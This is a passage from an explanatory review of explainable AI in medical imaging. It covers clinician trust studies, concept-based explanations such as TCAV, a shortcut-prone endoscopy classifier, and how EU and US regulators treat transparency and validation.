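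In the 2024 study, the clinicians' trust in the system rose much more than their accuracy when they were given explanations. Trust increased by 17.5%, and confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Their average trust rating was almost the same when the system was certain (6.95 out of 10) as when it was not (6.96). Ideally, the first rating would be higher. They also agreed with wrong diagnoses more often with explanations (67.9% of cases) than without them (63.0%). That difference was not significant, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the study can't rule out a substantial harm.

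Such a harm could arise from the 2024 network's two-feature rule, which meant that even a false alarm for melanoma came with two apparently good reasons. The 14 dermatologists who labelled the network's training images also knew each diagnosis when they chose the features, which makes it more likely that the features encode the diagnosis.

Other studies have found similar problems with explanations that are not based on concept vectors. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations led clinicians to rely far too much on a decision-support system, but could help when combined with heatmaps. Explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice, presumably because a wrong explanation then helped clinicians notice wrong advice. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians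 varying amounts of explanation for breast cancer diagnoses and found that more explanation did not always improve trust or performance.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found only six studies that tested concept-based explanations with clinicians, with partly positive results. In the largest, 46 participants at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. In a prostate MRI study, seven radiologists had positive results with interactive concept explanations, including in scoring accuracy. Two other studies tested heatmap-like methods with ten radiologists each. One group rated the explanations poorly, and the other detected lesions no more accurately. The review presents this as evidence that the type of explanation matters, but the evidence is weak because the groups were small and the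 study designs differed.

It is also unclear which clinicians benefit from explanations. Chanda and colleagues found in 2024 that clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from them, but in 2025 they found no link between experience and benefit. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which only the less experienced clinicians benefited. A hospital would therefore have to test a system with its own staff, and should include cases the system gets wrong.

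### Explanation or validation?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods often offer false hope for understanding decisions about individual patients. According to Chanda and colleagues, Ghassemi's group instead recommends thorough internal and external validation, meaning tests on data from the developer's own source and from elsewhere. Doctors can use a drug without knowing exactly how it works if good trials show that it is effective, and much the same could apply to a network.

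Many clinicians seem to want evidence of how well a tool performs. In a survey of Australian dermatologists, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 91% said that information on accuracy and performance was essential or highly important for trusting a tool. 90.2% said the same about information on its limitations, and 82% about information on the datasets and populations behind it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* cites a 37-member expert panel on AI-based biomarkers, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. The panel classed performance and generalizability as essential, but explainability only as recommended.

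A faulty classifier can still score high accuracy if the test images have the same flaw as the training images. The endoscopy network did well on held-out images, but these came from the same collection as its training data. Its external test was also a weak safeguard, because all 50 normal images came from a collection of pictures with instruments, while only 20 of the 50 abnormal images did. A network that treats instruments as a sign of normal tissue could do well on such a set because of that shortcut.

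But CRP and the pasted tubes revealed this fault, not TCAV, and measuring accuracy on altered images is already a form of validation. A team could have found the problem without any explanation method by counting errors separately for images with and without a tube, provided someone had thought of tubes. Concept explanations therefore seem most defensible as a way to choose which images to collect or alter for the next accuracy test. They do not replace that test, and Ghassemi and colleagues' objection to using them at the bedside still applies.

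### What regulators ask for

In regulation, "transparency" mostly means telling users what a product is for, how well it works and where it fails. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* distinguishes this from explainability, which it defines as evidence that accompanies a model's output, so a manufacturer can document a network thoroughly without being able to explain any of its diagnoses.

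Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. As adopted, the Act counts AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside assessment under EU device law. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform repeatably, reliably and as intended, supported by verification and validation. It contains no general duty to explain a network's individual outputs.

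In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its British and Canadian counterparts published guiding principles on transparency. Under these non-binding principles, manufacturers should clearly communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. Neither the principles nor the two EU laws mention TCAV, heatmaps or any other explanation method.

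The rules on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The right to information about the logic of such decisions belongs to the person affected, here the patient rather than the dermatologist. Chanda and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they claim, in the introduction and discussion of their 2024 paper, that it requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by end users.

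A TCAV score could therefore support an application for approval, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* notes that neither the FDA nor the European approval process specifies how much evidence on explainability is enough, so neither developers nor reviewers know how much an application needs. Regulators have nevertheless approved tools for detecting cancer in tissue slides, including Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen.

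### Recommendations for pathology

The same review proposes that the demands depend on the risk. For a low-risk task, such as sorting slides before a pathologist sees them, pictures highlighting the areas the network appears to use may be enough. For moderate risk, developers should also measure whether the highlighted features affect the output. High-risk uses should require several explanation methods and tests at more than one hospital. These are proposals to regulators and have no legal force.

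The review groups methods by five questions: where the network looked, how much each feature contributed, whether a region influences the output, why the network decided as it did, and what would reverse the decision. It lists TCAV under the "why" question, although TCAV doesn't establish that the network relies on a concept. To test a region's influence, the review recommends blurring it or filling it with neighbouring tissue instead of blacking it out. It also recommends reporting at least one gradient-based method together with one that alters the input, and describing where they disagree, which the endoscopy study supports.

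For TCAV, the review recommends testing several concept sets at different layers, with held-out examples from several hospitals and scanners. It also recommends that developers report which layer they analysed, how they defined each concept and how well the experts agreed on it. Few studies in pathology combine tests of concepts, tests of their influence on the output and comparisons between hospitals. The review describes TCAV as largely a research method and calls for studies of how pathologists use explanations in their daily work.
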